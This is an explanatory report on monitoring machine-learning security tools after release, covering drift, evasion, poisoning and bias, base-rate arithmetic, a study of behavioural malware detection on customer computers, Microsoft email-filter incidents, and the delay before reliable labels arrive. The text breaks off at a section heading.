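# Monitoring AI-powered cyber defence tools after deployment: drift, evasion, data poisoning and bias

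## What AI security tools do, and how they go wrong after release

Software for detecting attacks on computers dates from about 1980. It is needed because even a small office network can produce a million log records a day, far more than any security team could read. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) divides the field into two strategies. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known attack patterns. It has difficulty with attacks that are not on the list, and the list needs frequent updates. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. It therefore has a chance of catching new attacks, although Axelsson noted that an attacker might train such a system to accept the attacker's activity as ordinary.

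Much of the work of AI security tools is done by detectors, which are machine-learning models that score files, messages, network flows or user actions for signs of attack. The threshold is the score above which a detector raises an alert or blocks the item. Developers test a detector before release, using data collected up to that point. After release the data keep changing, sometimes because an attacker changes them, so the accuracy measured at release may no longer hold a few months later. Monitoring after deployment means finding out whether it still holds and, if not, why.

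### The main kinds of tool

A malware classifier takes a program file and estimates whether it is malicious. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, describe the usual steps. Software extracts attributes from the file, such as the fields in its header or the system functions it calls, and converts them into numbers called features. A model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless files then uses these features to produce the estimate. The attributes can come from the file as stored on disk or from a trial run on an isolated machine, which takes much longer. In one comparison that Ceschin and colleagues cite, a model working from a file's raw bytes needed 0.002 seconds per file, while a trial run needed 526 seconds. The trial-run method was also slightly less accurate (about 85% against 90%), though combining the two methods raised accuracy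 to almost 93%.

An email filter scores messages on features such as the sender's domain, the links and the wording, and quarantines those with high scores. By its own count, Microsoft detected more than 30 billion phishing emails in 2024 (Microsoft, 2025). Phishing emails also change quickly. According to Ceschin and colleagues, 68% of those that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

A network anomaly detector learns a profile of ordinary traffic (which machines exchange data, by which protocols, in what amounts) and gives high scores to traffic that departs from it. An office printer that starts sending gigabytes to an unfamiliar server at night would score high even if nobody had seen that attack before. But the model learns nothing about attacks themselves, so its alerts are hard to explain, and the analyst learns little except that the traffic was odd.

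User-behaviour analytics applies the same idea to people and their accounts. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes how Microsoft Sentinel, a commercial monitoring platform, scores each activity from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more abnormal activity. Sentinel builds each account's baseline from the history of that account, its peers and the whole organisation. Microsoft's *Tutorial* describes a common false alarm, in which one user signs in from both New York and London within an hour. This looks like a stolen password, but the user may just be using a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another location.

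Language-model triage tools take an alert from another tool, along with the records around it, and return a verdict. In March 2025 Microsoft introduced an agent of this kind for emails that users report as phishing, and has since extended it, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts. If the verdict is "false positive", the agent closes the alert; if it is "true positive", the incident stays open for an analyst. This could save analysts time. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* repeats Microsoft's claim that 90% of the emails users report as phishing are harmless, and that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish this for one email.

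Closing an alert is the risky step, because analysts may never look at it again. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common designs of language-model agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them from attacks. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports strong results for leading models on a simpler triage test, which supplied the relevant network recording with the alert. Tsegai and colleagues made the agents search for the evidence themselves, which is closer to an analyst's job. Both are laboratory results. In the harder test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, so the 40% figure may not hold for a different mix of attacks.

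### From event to label and back

For example, an accountant might receive an email attachment on a laptop that looks like an invoice but is a program. Security software on the laptop records the file and its attributes, and these records are called telemetry. The malware classifier turns the telemetry into a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the threshold at 0.80, so the tool holds the file and raises an alert. An analyst examines the file, finds that it downloads further malware, and enters a verdict. That verdict becomes the file's label, and the labelled file joins the training set for the next version of the model.

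Suppose instead that the score is 0.76. There is no alert, so no analyst looks at the file or gives a verdict. Unless someone discovers the damage another way, the file is either left out of the training data or added to it as harmless. Ceschin and colleagues warn that researchers often mislabel data in a similar way, by assuming that every program from an official app store is benign. Some of these programs carry malware, so a model trained on that assumption learns some malicious behaviour as legitimate.

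People choose the threshold and can change it without changing the model. Microsoft Sentinel lets customers compare a new threshold with the old one for some anomaly rules before putting it into use. Triage agents also have thresholds. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the basic set-up closes an alert if the model labels it "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more. A sudden change in alert numbers may therefore result from a change in settings, so anyone monitoring the tool needs a record of when the settings changed.

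Some tools also learn without a new version of the model. Microsoft recompiles the Sentinel baseline each time it is used, so an account's recent activity helps define what counts as normal for that account. An analyst using the Microsoft triage agent can overturn its verdict on an email, explain why in plain language and choose to save the explanation as a "lesson", which the agent then applies to similar emails.

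### Drift, evasion, poisoning and bias

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a detector receives, or in how likely a given input is to be malicious. A company that moves its files to a new cloud service, for example, changes its network telemetry overnight without any attacker being involved. A change in how likely an input is to be malicious is called concept drift. Password-protected archives might be a strong sign of malware one year but common the next, after the finance department starts using them. Attackers also cause drift by producing new programs. Ceschin and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% of the Windows malware released each day may belong to unknown families.

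Evasion means changing an attack so that a trained model scores it as harmless. The attacker alters their own file or message before the model scores it, and the model itself stays the same. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) therefore places evasion at the deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Poisoning means corrupting the data, labels or feedback from which a model learns, and it happens during labelling and retraining. NIST distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output for a few chosen samples, from backdoor poisoning, which makes the model err only when a chosen pattern is present. To use a backdoor, an attacker must alter the training data and also put the pattern in the item the model will examine. If a tool stores analysts' feedback as lessons, false feedback could have a similar effect without retraining.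 Microsoft's agent shows analysts a preview of each lesson before they save it, and a security administrator can reject lessons.

Bias means error rates that differ systematically between groups of users, senders, languages, regions or systems. It can enter when developers collect the training data, or when operators apply one threshold to groups whose ordinary behaviour differs. Ceschin and colleagues describe two malware detectors trained on data from different regions. Each missed far more malware from the other detector's region than from its own. A customer in the wrong region would have had a poor detector from the first day, even if nothing changed after release.

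Drift and evasion are the easiest pair to confuse, because in both cases the model is intact and the new items cause the problem. They differ in purpose. A criminal who rewrites a program to add a function contributes to drift, while one who rewrites it to score below the threshold is practising evasion, and the telemetry alone may not show which occurred. Poisoning takes effect only when the model, its baseline or its stored feedback changes, so the natural check is to compare behaviour before and after an update. This check can miss a backdoor, because ordinary files still score as they did before. Finding bias requires comparing results across groups at a single date, rather than over time.

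The categories can overlap. For example, if phishing changes in Portuguese but not in English, drift produces bias by making the tool less accurate in Portuguese than in English. NIST's taxonomy covers only failures that somebody causes on purpose, so a security team that monitors only for the attacks it lists would not be checking for ordinary drift or most bias.

### Why lost detection barely shows in the alert count

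Three quantities describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, and it depends on the other two and on how common attacks are. If *b* is the malicious share of all events, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

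precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If a network has a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate will flag 95 attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless events. Analysts will receive about 1,095 alerts, of which roughly 9% are real. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Situation | Attacks flagged | False alerts | All alerts | Precision |
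|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| Detection rate falls to 50% | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 4.8% |
| False-positive rate doubles to 0.2% | 95 | 2,000 | 2,095 | 4.5% |
| Detector unchanged, but only 53 attacks occur | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 4.8% |

When the detection rate falls to 50%, the detector misses 50 attacks a day instead of 5, and the number of alerts drops by about 4%. Nobody watching the alert count would notice, because chance alone would typically move the daily total by about 30 even if false alerts were independent of one another, and real networks vary more than that between a Monday and a Sunday. If the false-positive rate doubles, however, the analysts' workload nearly doubles, and they will probably complain the same day.

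Precision seems to be a better guide because it falls by almost half when detection does, but analysts must reach verdicts on the alerts before they can calculate it. The result is also the same on a day when attackers are simply less active, as the last row shows. Precision can also be insensitive to missed attacks. Axelsson worked through an example of an installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from about 66% to 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is around 2% even with perfect detection.

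Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor, because staff who see mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the problem remains and that the field still has no clear idea how low the rate needs to be. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a detector of malicious commands produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the rarity of real attacks. Unlike Axelsson, they would accept the extra false alerts and have analysts sift them, because tightening the model risks missing attacks. That is reasonable where analysts have the time. If each alert took 30 minutes, Microsoft's upper figure for a reported email, the 1,000 false alerts in the example would take 500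 hours a day.

Published figures on false alerts can be hard to interpret. *CORTEX* (2025) cites one study with false-positive rates near 99% and industry reports with 40–45%. These figures appear to be the share of alerts that are false (one minus precision). A false-positive rate in the strict sense is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, and a detector with a rate of 0.1% could produce either figure. Studies may also differ in what they count as false. Many alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* lists typical cases, including engineers using emergency access during an incident, nightly backups and staff travel.

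### What sets security apart from other uses of machine learning

AI security tools are harder to monitor than a model that forecasts electricity demand, where the company learns the next day how wrong every forecast was. Security teams don't get such quick feedback, attackers try to defeat their tools, and even large errors can go unnoticed.

Attackers adapt, but much of this adaptation consists of new malware and phishing campaigns that would have appeared whether or not the defender used machine learning. It is easy to overstate how often attackers target the model itself. Ceschin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which attacks on machine learning occurred, but ordinary security threats were the larger concern.

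Missed attacks are hard to find because attacks are rare. In the example above, when detection falls to 50%, the 50 missed attacks are among almost 999,000 events that raised no alert. An analyst picking from these events at random would have to examine about 20,000, on average, to find one missed attack. At the original detection rate, the analyst would have to examine about 200,000.

Labels also come late, and the first ones may be wrong. Antivirus labels for a new threat may not settle for 20 or 30 days. If developers mix old and new files before splitting them into training and test sets, the model learns from threats that nobody would yet have identified in real use, so its accuracy in pre-release tests comes out too high. Selective data can also inflate accuracy. Ceschin and colleagues report a malware model that reached almost 90% accuracy when researchers limited the number of malware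 families, but about 35% on the unfiltered collection. A monitoring team that uses the developer's figure as its baseline may therefore conclude that a tool has got worse when it never performed that well in use.

Perhaps the most awkward difference is that missed attacks seldom enter the training data, because the labels come mostly from the current model's alerts. A new version trained on those labels may do well on every attack its predecessor caught and still miss the ones it missed.

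## What the record shows about detectors failing in use

Nobody labels a missed attack at the time, but researchers can sometimes identify one years later. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines 26,000 programs that one antivirus company recorded running on its customers' Windows computers between January and July 2018. The company could not tell at the time whether these programs were harmful. The researchers later looked up the verdicts of other antivirus products and counted a program as malware if more than five of them flagged it. About 900 programs met that test, and these had got past the company's defences and infected real computers.

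### How much malware the models missed on users' computers

The study concerns detectors that judge a program by what it does when it runs, such as creating files or starting other programs. Researchers call the list of these actions a trace. Developers usually collect training traces by running programs on an isolated machine, called a sandbox. Sandbox runs are too slow for security software on a customer's laptop, so the software has to judge the trace a program leaves on the laptop itself. According to Kaya and colleagues, earlier studies had tested these detectors only on sandbox traces.

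The researchers had about a million traces from the customers' computers and gathered sandbox traces for about another 150,000 programs from the same period. They trained three published designs on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones, so that no model could learn from later data. They set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%. Some malicious programs had run on hundreds of computers, so the researchers picked one trace per program at random from its first day, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The table gives approximate figures for the simplest design, which did best on customers' computers.

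| Training traces | Test traces | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | 49% |
| Sandbox, with the researchers' improvements | Customers' computers | 22% |
| Customers' computers, with the researchers' improvements | Customers' computers | 52% |

The fall from 95% to 17% appeared as soon as the model was run on customers' traces, whereas drift usually means a gradual loss of accuracy. Earlier work that Kaya and colleagues cite found that kind of gradual loss, with a drop of more than 50% over two years as malware changed.

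A drift test detected the difference between traces from sandboxes and those from customers' computers. When tuned to reject 10% of sandbox traces as unfamiliar, it rejected 53% of the malicious customer traces and 39% of the harmless ones. But excluding the unfamiliar traces did little to help the detector. At a stricter setting, the test rejected about two-thirds of the malicious traces, and the detector still caught only about 26% of the malware among those that remained.

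### Why the sandbox results were so much better

Much of the gap comes from the order in which antivirus products run their checks. They typically check a program against lists and signatures first, then apply a model to the file on disk, and use the behavioural detector only on whatever they still can't classify, so it gets the hard cases. Malware from no known family made up 23.8% of the malicious programs in the customer test set, but only 4.8% of those in the test set from public collections. When the researchers changed the mix of malware in the sandbox test to match the mix on customers' computers, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, even though the model and sandbox were the same.

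The harmless programs were harder to classify too. Almost 8% of them came from Microsoft, and nearly all of those were updates to its antivirus product, Windows Defender. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and the model gave them scores about two and a half times the average for harmless programs. Researchers often leave out files on which antivirus products disagree. Doing so in this test would have raised the measured detection rate of the model trained on customers' traces from 49% to 67%.

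Some of what the models learned was true only in a sandbox. Many malicious programs check whether they are running in one and stop early if so, which leaves short traces. A model trained on those traces learns that a short trace suggests malware, but on customers' computers very short traces were no more likely than others to be malicious. Software installed in the sandbox also misled the models. One Chinese company had apparently installed a Chinese web browser, Sogou Explorer, on its sandbox, and malware that infects other programs attached itself to the browser. The browser appeared in the traces of 9% of the programs run there, all of them malware, but in the traces of only 0.2% of programs on customers' computers, none of them malware.

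Programs also behave differently from one computer to the next. The launcher for Roblox, a game platform, sometimes downloads many files and sometimes starts a game. One of two sandboxes recorded a download and the other recorded little more than a log file. Neither recorded the start of a game, because no player was there to click. Malware varies even more than harmless software, since it may wait for commands or run only where it finds a particular flaw. A detector can therefore catch a malicious program on one computer and miss the same program on another.

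The researchers designed their improvements to address these causes. For the sandbox-trained model, they matched the mix of malware families in training to the mix on customers' computers, and penalised the model for treating the same program differently in two sandboxes. For the model trained on customers' traces, they labelled doubtful files as between harmless and malicious, and applied a similar penalty for treating the same program differently on different computers. The gains were small. The test set had about 400 malicious programs, so a rise from 49% to 52% means catching roughly ten more.

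### How far the figures apply to commercial products

The detection rates are for the last stage of an antivirus product, and the whole product would do much better. In an example from Kaya and colleagues, the earlier stages catch 95% of malware and the last stage catches 80% of the rest, so the product catches 99%. If the last stage caught only 49%, the product would still catch about 97.5%. The remaining 2.5% matters because a program that reaches the last stage is already running on someone's computer.

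The researchers also tested published designs on recorded data, not the company's own live detector. A large vendor can train on traces from its own customers, so the 49% figure is probably a better guide to commercial products than the 17% figure, which applies to models built the way most published research builds them. Vendors also have far more data. When the researchers trained on a quarter, half and all of their customer data, the detection rate rose from 35% to 41% to 46%. If each further doubling added five points, matching the sandbox result would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times as much data. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap.

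Other features of the study make the models look better than they would be in use. The researchers had so few malicious programs that they chose model settings using results on the test set itself. When they instead chose settings using sandbox results, which are all that a developer without customer data has, the simplest design caught about 11% of the malware rather than 17%. The models also read the whole trace, so they can flag a program only after it has finished, when ransomware may already have encrypted the user's files.

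The data are eight years old and come from one company's customers, though in more than 100 countries. They cover only Windows programs and exclude network activity. The malware of 2018 has largely gone, so 49% is not a current estimate. The causes of the gap are less specific to that year, because behavioural detectors still get the cases that other checks could not settle, and a sandbox still differs from an office laptop.

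### Harmless email that Microsoft blamed on a model

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Microsoft's email and link filters failed several times on a scale that made the news, each time by blocking something harmless.

For about 50 hours between 22 and 24 April 2025, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, flagged messages with Adobe links as spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. Microsoft said its machine-learning model had misclassified the messages because they resembled those used in spam attacks. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam* reports that the company applied a procedure called "Replay Time Travel" to the affected links and changed the model's logic to reduce false positives.

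False alarms from Microsoft Defender also caused a leak of confidential data. Users uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing data from hundreds of companies to ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files and links. ANY.RUN traced the surge in uploads to the false alarms and made the analyses private.

On 25 April, less than a day after the Adobe incident ended, Exchange Online started moving mail from Gmail accounts to junk folders. Microsoft gave the same explanation in almost the same words. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that this time Microsoft had returned to the previous version of the model by 1 May. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* puts Microsoft's final update a little over six days after the problem started. Until then, administrators could try to let Gmail messages through by writing their own rules.

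Microsoft's explanation reveals little, because almost any message that a spam filter wrongly blocks resembles spam in some way. Restoring the old model fixed the Gmail problem, so the new version probably introduced the fault, and Gmail messages themselves had probably not changed. The Adobe case is harder to diagnose. An update may have made the model stricter, or criminals may have begun sending more Adobe links, in which case the model was reacting to drift.

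### Failures that came from rules or remain unexplained

In a longer failure, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), dates the incident from 5 to 12 February 2026, about seven and a half days. Microsoft attributed it to an updated rule for spotting malicious links and released the quarantined messages.

Microsoft's first explanation referred to "ever-evolving criteria" for suspicious messages, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*. Its preliminary post-incident report was more specific, describing a logic error in rules meant to catch new password-stealing campaigns. According to a summary of that report, *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), the rules flagged thousands of legitimate links, blocked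 links in both email and Teams messages, and sent administrators false warnings that users had clicked on malicious links. Microsoft tried to withdraw the rules, but further bugs in its security-signature systems delayed the rollback.

Rules also caused a failure in November 2026, when Microsoft's servers refused some legitimate mail to Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、Outlook.com宛てメールが届かない不具合を修正 迷惑メール判定の誤りが原因* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed an update to its anti-spam rules, rolled it back and restored service on 9 November, about four days after the first cases. The rollback did not necessarily recover the lost mail, because the servers had refused the messages outright and senders had to send them again.

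People outside Microsoft found this failure first. ENTER.CO's *Outlook.com ya rechaza correos de dominios que no tienen DMARC* reports that MailRoute, an email-filtering company, recorded rejections on 5 November. Two days later the email specialist Al Iverson reproduced them by deleting several of his own domains' DMARC records, which tell other mail servers what to do with messages that fail identity checks. Another firm, DMARKOFF, found that all 16 of its test mailboxes refused mail from a domain without a DMARC record, and that adding even the most permissive record solved the problem.

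A missing DMARC record could not explain every rejection, although these tests made it look as if Microsoft had quietly begun to require DMARC from everyone. Clubic's *Outlook.com : si vous ne recevez plus d'email c'est normal, c'est un bug* reported that the servers also refused messages that had apparently passed all the identity checks, and sometimes accepted the same message a few minutes later. Outsiders could find one condition that led to rejection, but they could not see the rule update behind it.

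On 2 September 2026, Safe Links, a Microsoft Defender feature that checks links in emails and Teams messages, blocked links to Google Search for about seven and a half hours. Microsoft blamed "inaccurate" behaviour in its threat-detection process, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. That vague explanation could refer to a model, a rule or a list of bad addresses. Microsoft issued a fix, warned that it would take time to reach everyone, and said it was reviewing how it rates the reputation of links.

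An earlier run of rejections at Outlook.com, in about February and March 2026, is also unexplained. Slashdot's *Emails To Outlook.com Rejected By Faulty Or Overzealous Blocking Rules* relays a report that the likely cause was a faulty block list or an overly strict reputation score for the senders' network addresses. In a notice on its support page for senders, Microsoft acknowledges that its servers may reject mail from certain addresses at higher rates, but gives no cause.

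Some failures that look similar to users have nothing to do with detection. On 12 November 2026, three days after Microsoft fixed the Outlook.com rejections, a much larger email outage began, and one tracking site logged more than a million problem reports that day. Microsoft blamed the systems that connect users to Exchange Online, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outlook Down Again*. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was not a detection failure either, but the result of a faulty update to security software that crashed Windows computers.

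The incidents are too few to show whether models fail more often or for longer than rules. Microsoft blamed a model for two failures, which lasted about two and six days, and rules for two others, which lasted about four and 7.5 days. The distinction hardly matters to a customer during a failure, because both kinds lead to more harmless mail in quarantine or more complaints from senders. emailexpert's *Microsoft Exchange Online Flags Legitimate Emails as Phishing, According to Multiple Reports* advises organisations to watch for unusual spikes in quarantined mail.

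These cases also can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because Microsoft did not publish the number of harmless messages that its filters handled and wrongly blocked. Only administrators who log in can see its detailed notices, so the public relies largely on press accounts. All these failures were Microsoft's, but they do not show that its filters are worse than others, because its email services have a huge number of users and mistakes there are more likely to attract reporters.

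### Why missed attacks rarely become public

When a filter blocks a legitimate message, someone is usually waiting for it, and the sender often knows that it failed. In November 2026 senders received error messages, and within days there were hundreds of complaints on Microsoft's forums and Reddit. Blocking legitimate mail also interrupts a service that customers pay for, so it is the kind of problem that Microsoft's system for announcing service problems covers. A phishing email that gets through doesn't interrupt the service. The recipient sees one more message in the inbox, and the filter's records list it as harmless.

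False positives can stay hidden as well. *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*, in IBTimes UK, claimed that most people affected by the February quarantines did not know, though it is unclear how anyone could have counted them. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* points out that recipients could not find the mail refused in November, because it never reached even their spam folders. Still, false positives are easier to discover than missed attacks, because a sender can ring about an unanswered invoice and an administrator can search a quarantine folder, while an attacker has no reason to report an attack that got through.

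Missed attacks tend to be discovered through their consequences, in records that have little to do with the tool that missed them. TrendAI's *How AiTM Phishing Bypassed MFA to Hijack a Microsoft 365 Mailbox* describes how criminals took over a finance employee's mailbox after the employee clicked a link in a phishing email, then used it to try to redirect payments to their own bank accounts. The investigators relied on sign-ins from foreign addresses and new mailbox rules because the employee's computer had produced no useful alert. This is a security company's account of a single case, so it shows how a miss can be discovered but not how common misses are.

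Vendors are better placed to measure misses because they hold the telemetry. Kaya and colleagues could do their study only because an earlier project had given researchers access to an antivirus company's records. In 2024, they knew of no other dataset of malware behaviour on users' computers that researchers had analysed. The terms of use bar them from sharing the data, so they offered to test other people's models on it.

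The public incidents don't prove that email filters are generally too strict. A vendor that responded only to complaints would keep making its filter more lenient, and few customers would notice the extra attacks that got through. Microsoft says that phishing links on widely trusted file-sharing platforms, including its own SharePoint, frequently get past email filters. A filter that trusts such links will miss those attacks, but distrusting them may repeat the Adobe mistake.

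## Measuring accuracy when the true answers arrive late

Label delay is the time between a detector's decision and reliable knowledge of whether it was right. It can last for months, and attacks keep getting through in the meantime. In the earlier example, 45 more attacks got through each day after the detection rate fell from 95% to 50%. If reliable labels take 30 days to arrive, about 1,350 extra attacks will have got through before the team's accuracy figures start to fall.

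### Where labels come from

The main sources of labels are analysts, sandboxes, users and services that run many antivirus products at once. An analyst can judge an item in context, for example by asking a colleague whether they were expecting an invoice. But the work needs expertise, and Ceschin and colleagues describe the analyst as a bottleneck. An analyst might spend half an hour on a reported email, in addition to the time it waits in the queue.

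A sandbox run takes minutes and needs no expert, but a clean run is weak evidence that a program is harmless, because malware may behave differently on a user's computer. The USENIX Enigma conference talk *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023) describes this problem using data from 5.6 million computers.

User reports have no fixed delay. Cloudflare, which sells an email filter, points out in *From reactive to proactive* (2026) that these reports depend on somebody noticing the failure and taking the time to send the message in. Many emails that a filter misses are presumably never reported.

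Researchers rely heavily on VirusTotal, a service that runs an uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus engines and returns each engine's verdict. They usually count a file as malware if at least a set number of engines flag it. Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2023) found that VirusTotal's link scanners commonly disagree about whether a link is malicious, which makes links difficult to label this way.

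Security companies combine these sources. *AI Total* (Sopan and Berlin, 2021) describes how Sophos labelled files using sandbox reports, handwritten signatures, the file's age, how many times customers had encountered it, and a weighted vote of other vendors. The labels changed as evidence came in, so the measured accuracy changed too. A model's detection rate for March could therefore be different when recalculated in May, even though the model and the files were the same.

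### How verdicts change on VirusTotal

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows programs every day for more than a year after their first submission. More than half of the changes in engines' verdicts were brief glitches that typically lasted a day. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but in about 15% of cases the same version of an engine changed its verdict on the same file. Even after 50 days, only about 9% of the files had reached a point after which no engine changed its verdict.

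Counting how many engines flagged a file helped much more. When one flag was enough to label a file as malware, about 42% of the files changed label at some point during the study. Requiring two flags reduced this to about 3%. *Maat* (2020) reports a similar pattern for Android apps. Almost 85% had at least one engine's verdict change between two dates, but fewer than a quarter had three or more changes. Even so, a stable label may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that the verdicts of some groups of engines are strongly correlated, so five flags may be weaker evidence than five independent ones. They also found that 104 of 115 research papers using VirusTotal had collected the verdicts only once.

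The average detection rate for malicious files settles sooner than individual verdicts do. Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, followed 1,500 recently submitted malicious files for 90 days. On average, about 64% of engines flagged a file on the first day, rising to almost 69% over 30 days and barely changing after that. The result fits the usual estimate that labels need 20 or 30 days to settle, but it may be too optimistic for missed attacks because the files came from a public malware collection, so somebody had already recognised them as malicious.

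For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected VirusTotal reports within a day of each file's first submission and again at least 90 days later. They found 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that at least five unrelated engines flagged after a rescan 30 or more days later. A team using the first labels would have counted these files as harmless, so it would have recorded a model's misses as correct results and its detections as false positives. Sopan and Berlin describe the same problem at Sophos, where an apparent surge in false positives sometimes meant that the model had found a threat other vendors were still missing.

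The late-detected files were also hard for a new model. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier that caught about 94% of the malware in an ordinary test, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They then measured how well it separated the late-detected files from harmless ones, using a score that combines precision and detection rate across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.57, compared with 0.997 in the ordinary test. The score fell partly because malware made up only about 2% of the files in this test, compared with half in the ordinary one. Rarity can't explain the whole drop, because the classifier scored 0.90 in a third test where malware was even rarer and came from families absent from the training data.

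Labels can also change from malicious to benign. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps, compares old verdicts with current ones. Of the 2017 apps previously labelled as malware, 5.2% are now labelled benign. The figure is 3.2% for 2018 and below 1% for all other years.

There is no agreed waiting time. *SEED* (2026), a method for updating malware detectors, tests delays of one, three and 11 months before storing new labels for repeated training. After 11 months the labels may be reliable, but an accuracy figure based on them could describe a model that the vendor has already replaced. *ADAPT* (2025) avoids the wait by treating the model's own predictions as temporary labels. This may help a model adapt, but it can't measure accuracy, because the predictions would be compared with themselves.

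### Why analysts need to check more than the alerts

Analysts who check every alert learn the tool's precision but not its detection rate, because missed attacks do not trigger alerts. In the example network, they would find 95 attacks, which could be 95% of the total or 10%.

Analysts can estimate how many attacks the detector missed by checking a random sample of the events it passed. Suppose they check 3,000 and find no attacks. If a share *p* of all passed events are attacks, the probability of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of passed events that are attacks is therefore about 0.1%. For a sample of *n* events with no attacks, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

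A bound of 0.1% means up to 1,000 missed attacks per million events, ten times the total number of attacks in the example, so the analysts have learned almost nothing. They would need about 60,000 clean checks to lower the bound to 50 per million. The table assumes that the detector catches 95 attacks per million events and that each check takes one minute, which is quick.

| Clean checks | Most attacks missed, per million events | Lowest detection rate | Analyst time |
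|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 50 hours |
| 60,000 | 50 | 66% | 1,000 hours |
| 600,000 | 5 | 95% | 10,000 hours |

Even these figures depend on luck. A detector that works as well as it did at release still misses about five attacks per million events, so a sample of 60,000 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. If the analysts find exactly one, the upper bound rises from 50 to about 79 per million. A sample of 600,000 would contain three missed attacks on average, and would rarely contain none.

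Analysts also make mistakes. If they mistake one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack, they will make about six false reports in 60,000 checks. Even if the detection rate had fallen to 50%, the same sample would contain only about three real attacks.

### Sampling near the threshold

Analysts can find more missed attacks by concentrating their checks on events that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a detector lets through a million events, including 50 attacks. Of these attacks, 40 are among the 10,000 highest-scoring events and 10 are among the other 990,000. If analysts check 2,000 events from the high-scoring group and 1,000 from the rest, they can expect to find about eight attacks, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of 3,000 from all the events. Because they checked one in five of the high-scoring events, they then weight each attack found in that group by five, so eight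 finds give an estimate of 40.

This method works much less well for low-scoring events. If analysts check a sample of 1,000 and find no attacks, the group could still contain almost 3,000 missed attacks. If they find one, it counts as 990 attacks and outweighs the rest of the estimate. The method measures near misses well but gives little information about attacks that the model confidently scores as harmless, which may include those that successfully evade detection.

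### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the team sends harmless imitations of attacks through the live tool and counts how many it catches. The team already knows the right answers, so there is no label delay. With 20 imitations a day, a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 50% would typically reduce the number caught from 19 to 10, which the team could notice the same day.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, ran a test of this kind on link scanners, using phishing sites they had built. Even the best vendors missed 30% of the sites, though that figure is too old to be a good guide to current products. Some vendors' own scanners gave different results from the versions on VirusTotal, and new results took time to reach VirusTotal. A company testing its own filter should therefore send the seeds through that filter rather than look them up on a public service.

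The main weakness is that the result applies only to attacks that resemble the seeds. If real attackers have moved on to a new technique, the detector may catch every seed and miss most attacks. A harmless imitation may also lack the feature the detector looks for, and the detector is then right to pass it. Reusing seeds can inflate the result, because the vendor may add them to its list of known threats. The tool will then catch them however badly it handles anything new. The team also has to keep seeds out of the training data and the precision figures.

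### Rescanning archives and comparing tools

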